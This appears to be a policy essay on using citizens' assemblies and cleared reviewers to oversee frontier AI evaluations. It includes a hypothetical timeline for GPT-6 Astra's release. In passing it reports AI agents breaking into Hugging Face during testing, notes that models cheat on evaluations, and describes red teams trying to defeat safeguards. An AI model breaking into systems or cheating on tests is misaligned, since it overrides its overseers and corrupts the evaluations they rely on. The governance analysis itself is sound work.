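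A drawback of secret review is that the wider public must trust the reviewers. IPCO will not confirm whether ministers have issued any national security notices, which can oblige telecoms companies to take secret steps, but it says the policies for handling such notices are sound. The public cannot check this, and information from IPCO has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests since 2024. IPCO's funding is another reason for caution, because the home secretary, who issues many of the warrants, also sets its budget, and cut it by about 4% for 2025–26. IPCO had already reduced the number of judges from 15 to 13 and each judge's commitment from 90 days a year to 80. Even if the judges did nothing else, each would have to review about seven applications per working day to get through as many as were made in 2024.

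An AI review body could give people better grounds for trust by publishing how often its members catch planted flaws, and by getting its funding from a source that the officials under review do not control. It could also accept confidential reports from developers' employees, as IPCO does from people in the agencies it oversees. Some of the secrecy could end after a fixed time. Evaluators could publish the details of a hacking test once companies had repaired the flaws it used, and outsiders could then check whether the reviewers had described it fairly. Instructions for making a pathogen might stay dangerous for decades, so the public would have to rely on the reviewers for much longer in those cases.

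## Citizens' assemblies on AI: what has been tried and proposed

A few reviewers with security clearance could read a secret evaluation, but they could not tell an official how much danger the public would accept. Opinion polls give only a rough idea. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) covers five American polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. A regulator could not decide from such answers alone whether to delay a particular model.

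A citizens' assembly could go further, because its members have time to learn about a problem and debate it. Governments and other organisations have held more than 1,000 such deliberations, according to DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, June 2023) proposed using them for AI. Hélène Landemore is a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang was then Taiwan's digital minister.

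### What companies have tried

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit, ran an exercise in which about 1,000 Americans voted online on short statements about how an AI model should behave. Participants could also add their own statements. The organisers removed duplicates and statements they thought unworkable, then turned those with wide support into a constitution, the written principles Anthropic uses to train a model. About half of the ideas matched Anthropic's own constitution. Anthropic trained a model on the public version, and its answers were less biased than the standard model's in some areas, according to Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*.

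The participants never had to persuade one another, so the exercise was closer to a survey than to an assembly. It had a small effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company added one of the public's principles, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. But Anthropic's own staff wrote the new constitution it published in January 2026, with advice from the model and a few outside experts.

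In 2025 Anthropic also used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. But Claude users may well think better of AI than people who avoid it, and the participants didn't hear anyone else's reasons.

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, also from 2023, gave ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, $100,000 each to design ways of consulting the public. Landemore, who advised the programme, complains that it came to very little compared with what OpenAI could have supported. That year OpenAI and CIP asked roughly 1,000 Americans which risks from AI mattered most. According to Tang, participants did not want OpenAI to keep privately adjusting one model for everybody. This exercise came closer than the others to choosing what evaluators should test, but it did not oblige OpenAI to test anything.

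Meta's Community Forums involved much more discussion. In 2022, nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries met online in small groups to discuss bullying in virtual reality. Meta held two more forums, in 2023 and 2024, on generative AI. Each had over 1,000 participants, and the topics included how open chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep data. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which helped run the forums, surveys participants before and after they deliberate to see whether their views change. Rose (2026), who worked on the forums at Meta, reports in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that they have grown into a project shared by several companies.

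Meta, then called Facebook, once promised to obey user votes on its policies if 30% of users took part. Fewer than 1% did in 2012, and the company abandoned the system. Choosing people by lot avoids this problem because the organisers need only a few hundred to take part.

### Panels that governments convened

Belgium convened a panel on AI in early 2024, while it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU. Sixty residents chosen by lot met over three weekends and wrote a set of messages about AI in Europe. Negotiators had already agreed on the main terms of the AI Act, so the panel could not influence them much.

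Taiwan's assembly in March 2024 had a narrower subject: online advertisements that used AI to impersonate well-known people and cheat the public. Tang, whose ministry convened it, says the government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and chose 447 volunteers who together resembled the population. They sat at tables of ten, and an idea went forward only if the other nine people at the table accepted it. A Taiwanese language model then combined the proposals. Tang reports that 85% of members agreed with the result and the rest could accept it.

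Taiwan's legislature passed an anti-fraud law that July, although no party had a majority. Tang says the fraudulent advertisements fell by 94% within a year. This is the best evidence that an assembly on AI can influence policy, though it comes from the former minister responsible. The law and its enforcement probably caused much of the fall, and the legislature might have passed a similar law without an assembly. According to Tang, the ministry now consults the people affected by each category of AI risk.

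The exercises by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and the Belgian and Taiwanese panels did not examine any capability evaluations, and their results did not bind any company or government. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) offers a framework for judging how democratic such efforts are. Most of these would probably rank low because the organisers kept the power to decide.

Weil (2026) argues that American democracy has plenty of public input but struggles to turn it into policy. If so, more consultation might not help. Taiwan's assembly had an advantage because it answered a question that legislators were ready to act on.

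### A global assembly as a witness

Eleven days after Amodei called for slower AI development, Landemore and Tang (2026) argued in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* for an assembly that would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of developers and national governments. They start with why companies and governments keep racing even when their leaders say they would rather slow down.

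Landemore and Tang compare the situation to a stag hunt, a story from the philosopher Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Everyone would rather have the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts that the others will stay. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do.

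Some invented numbers show why confidence matters so much. Suppose each of two companies values a shared slowdown at 4, racing ahead at 3, and slowing down while the other races at 0. If q is the probability that the other company slows down, slowing down is the better choice when

4q > 3

or when q is above 75%. If there are six companies and all must slow down for it to work, each needs to be about 94% sure of every one of the other five, assuming they decide independently.

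According to Landemore and Tang, companies and governments can get this confidence from verification together with a witness whom all sides believe. Embedded evaluators could provide some of the verification. But the companies bring in these evaluators and set the thresholds they apply, so Landemore and Tang think the evaluators cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. A global assembly could act as the independent witness.

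A witness can help only if the parties prefer a shared slowdown to winning. President Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", as Hendrix reports. A government that prefers winning would keep racing even if it were certain its rival would stop.

It is also unclear what laypeople could add on questions of fact. If the assembly only read METR's report and endorsed it, an official in Beijing would learn nothing new about the model. To add anything, the assembly would need to choose evaluators from several countries, set their questions and hear their answers without a company editing them. Governments would probably be more reassured about the facts if they sent their own inspectors, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their 1987 missile treaty. An assembly would be better placed to judge whether the pace was slow enough for everyone else.

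In August, Landemore had suggested a way to start sooner, with three stages:

1. AI models would consult people around the world and produce a draft within months, setting out what people want AI to do and what it should never do.
2. People would then deliberate with each other online and correct the draft.
3. National and local assemblies, ideally with referendums, would feed into a global assembly that could approve, amend or replace the text.

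Landemore expects the resulting "constitution" to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but governments face consequences for ignoring. She acknowledges that the AI models might distort what people told them, citing a study by The Economist which found that many of 25 leading models reflected values more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries it compared. The companies would also control the first stage, because only they can reach a billion people quickly. That might be tolerable for a general statement of values, but the companies should not run a consultation on how strictly to test their own models.

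An earlier proposal by Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas would give laypeople more power over an individual company. A citizens' assembly with members from around the world would replace or join OpenAI's appointed board, according to Democracy Without Borders.

### A council of a hundred

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, the law scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) proposes a representative council of 100 Americans, chosen at random for two-year terms. They would spend three months learning about AI, then select three constitutions from those submitted by developers, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. A developer that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three. Compliance would be voluntary, but few companies would turn down so much government business.

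This would give the council real influence over how models behave, but not over how much danger from their abilities the public should accept. A constitution describes what a model should do, but a model trained to refuse to help with hacking may still be able to hack. The council would need another power to deal with such abilities, such as making contracts conditional on a satisfactory evaluation.

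The three-month briefing would give members far more time to learn than the six days in South Australia, but it would also give whoever wrote the material a great deal of influence. Frazier would have AI experts from government and industry compile it, probably with a central role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre would also analyse the proposed constitutions, test models trained on them and suggest amendments. Members might come to understand AI very well but still see it mainly as the centre and the developers do.

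Rules for choosing witnesses would reduce this danger, and the organisers could also measure it. They could divide the council at random, give one half a briefing written by industry and the other one written by critics, and take a vote before the halves exchanged briefings. With only 50 people in each half, the votes would have to differ by about 20 percentage points for the organisers to be reasonably sure that the gap was not chance. A gap that large would show that the briefings were swaying the vote, but not which briefing was more accurate.

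### A citizens' track at the United Nations

The Citizens' Track leaves most decisions to governments but tries to get the public heard first. Its supporters launched it in July 2026 on the sidelines of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to MLex's *AI rules need public input to avoid legitimacy crisis* (2026). The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) describes its three parts: international bodies would consult the public, communities would hold their own assemblies, and a "docking point" would connect the two.

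Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* (2026) explains that the Citizens' Track on AI is modelled on a citizens' track on climate policy launched at the COP30 conference. In September the AI track was still designing a toolkit for community assemblies, with workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington.

Much depends on where communities' reports enter the UN process. More than 3,000 people and delegations from 163 countries attended the July Dialogue, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026), and a village assembly's report could easily be overlooked at that scale. The track would be more useful for overseeing evaluations if communities answered a specific question, such as which harms a test must cover, and the UN's scientific panel had to reply.

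Using existing assemblies could save time. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) included the idea of an expert group that would pay for deliberation in existing bodies. For example, the group might ask a standing climate assembly to consider AI's effects on the environment.

### Values beforehand, review afterwards

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that citizens’ assemblies should decide what a society values and how much risk it will accept. They could also set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and review afterwards whether institutions acted properly. Xiyue argues against having them diagnose technical incidents, because that requires speed and specialised knowledge and may involve information too dangerous to share.

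A larger group is more likely to leak a secret. If each person has a 99.5% chance of keeping one, the chance that nobody leaks it is about 94% in a group of 12, but only about 61% in an assembly of 100. The 99.5% figure is invented, but an assembly clearly should not read instructions for making a pathogen. Lay reviewers with security clearance could read them on its behalf.

An assembly could not have worked out how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, as Xiyue says, so it would need somebody else's diagnosis before it could judge whether OpenAI had behaved properly. The questions that OpenAI agreed with METR and Redwood did not include whether the company's safeguards had worked. A reviewing assembly should therefore be able to add questions before the investigation starts. It should also be able to cross-examine the investigators when they finish, as the Cambridge board did with biologists,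 without doing the research itself.

Rose proposes a similar division, in which the public chooses values and priorities and experts put them into practice. This division works only if experts report the value judgements they make along the way, such as METR's rule for scoring cheating.

### An illustration: 27 days before GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out GPT-6 Astra reaching its Critical level for hacking, and began releasing the model 27 days later, on 3 September. The table shows what three kinds of citizens' body, none of which existed, might have done in that time. It assumes that OpenAI would have cooperated and that only the body in the last column had the legal power to delay the release.

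| Date | Newly convened assembly | Standing panel | Panel applying limits set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Organisers start to recruit members | Members receive notice of a meeting | OpenAI's statement puts the release on hold |
| 8–16 August | Recruitment continues | Members question OpenAI and ask for a second team of evaluators | Members confirm the hold and appoint a team to test the safeguards |
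| 17–30 August | Recruitment continues | The team works, and members hear a first report and a critic | The team tries to defeat the safeguards |
| 1 September: OpenAI finds that Astra is Critical | No members yet | Members meet urgently to finish their advice | Members compare the team's results with the limits |
| 3 September | Recruitment is nearly complete | OpenAI has the panel's advice but may ignore it | Release begins only if Astra has met the limits |

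A newly convened assembly would have finished much too late. If recruitment took four weeks and the members met on seven consecutive weekends, they would have finished on 18 October, 45 days after the release began. The French climate convention also met for seven weekends, but over about nine months. Organisers could have recruited faster by text message, as Taiwan did, and perhaps held two weekends of meetings before the release, but the members would then have had to judge Astra while still learning what a capability evaluation was.

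**A standing panel** could have met for eight days over four weekends. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* argues that panels chosen by lot can reconvene quickly enough to keep up with technology. That is plausible for the members, but producing the evidence also takes time. The second team would have had about two weeks with Astra, less than METR's one evaluator spent on part of Anthropic's monitoring system. OpenAI's own finding came only two days before the release, so the panel would have needed to prepare advice for both possible results. Companies can also cultivate a permanent panel more easily, which is a good reason to give members fixed terms.

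**A panel with limits set in advance** would have had the least to decide in August. Suppose that an assembly had taken several months in 2025 to agree on this rule, and the legislature had made it law:

- No outside customer may use a model that might be Critical until a team that the developer did not choose has spent ten days trying to defeat its safeguards.
- The team must find no way round the safeguards that a competent criminal could repeat.
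- The hold ends after 60 days unless the panel renews it and publishes its reasons.

The ten days would have fitted within the 27, so Astra might have been released on time if it had passed. If it had failed, OpenAI could have improved the safeguards while the hold continued. The assembly would already have settled how much risk was acceptable, so members would not have had to decide that while customers waited.

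One weakness of this design is that OpenAI's honest statement of doubt would have triggered the hold. A company that knew this might try harder to rule out the Critical level, or say nothing until it had to. Independent evaluators and officials should therefore be able to trigger the hold too. The hold might also keep a useful tool from people who defend hospitals and banks, which the assembly would have to weigh when writing the rule. A rule about customers also would not cover attacks during testing, such as the one on Hugging Face.

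### Deciding for people who were not there

A legal hold would let a few people chosen by lot restrict what millions of others may use. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving such bodies the power to decide. She argues that the members may resemble the population when they arrive, but deliberation is supposed to change their minds. If it does, their conclusions are no longer those of the wider population, which has not heard the evidence or the arguments and would have to obey the members blindly.

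Suppose 60% of the public opposed delaying Astra, but 70% of an assembly favoured a delay after hearing evidence for two weekends. Someone outside the assembly who still opposed the delay could not tell whether the same evidence would have persuaded them, and could not vote the members out. Lafont thinks assemblies should inform public debate and challenge decisions rather than make them, so that other citizens can make up their own minds.

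Landemore replies, in *Open Democracy* (2020), that voters already defer to elected legislators without taking part in their deliberations. Choosing members by lot gives everybody an equal chance to serve, and a majority of citizens can authorise an assembly by voting to create it. Referendums and open proceedings can involve people whom the lottery missed. In her August essay she also points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion rather than discarding the constitutions. That shows how an institution can improve after an unfair start, but it gives the people left out little reason to obey in the meantime.

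The comparison with legislators is more persuasive, although voters can't remove people chosen by lot as they can legislators. For the hold on Astra, a legislature could make up for most of that difference by writing the panel's powers into law, limiting how long a hold can last and keeping the right to overrule it. Voters could then blame legislators for a bad rule. The law could also require a large majority to renew a hold, because a narrow vote is weak evidence of what other citizens would have decided. If the public were evenly divided, a random council of 100 would still split 55 to 45 or more widely over a third of the time.

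A global assembly has no legislature above it and no worldwide electorate to authorise it. Tang has suggested linking such an assembly to regional ones and to open online discussions, which would involve more people but would not give them a vote on its powers. Lafont's objection is therefore a strong argument against letting a global assembly make binding decisions, but a much weaker one against letting it serve as a witness, which governments can hear without having to obey.

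The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* makes a different criticism of the research on assemblies, urging researchers to pay more attention to enduring publics and how they shape collective behaviour. An assembly usually disbands after it reports, as the Cambridge board did. If a government then ignored the assembly's limits on AI, the members would have no organisation through which to object, whereas a trade union or a patients' group could keep pressing the government until the next election.
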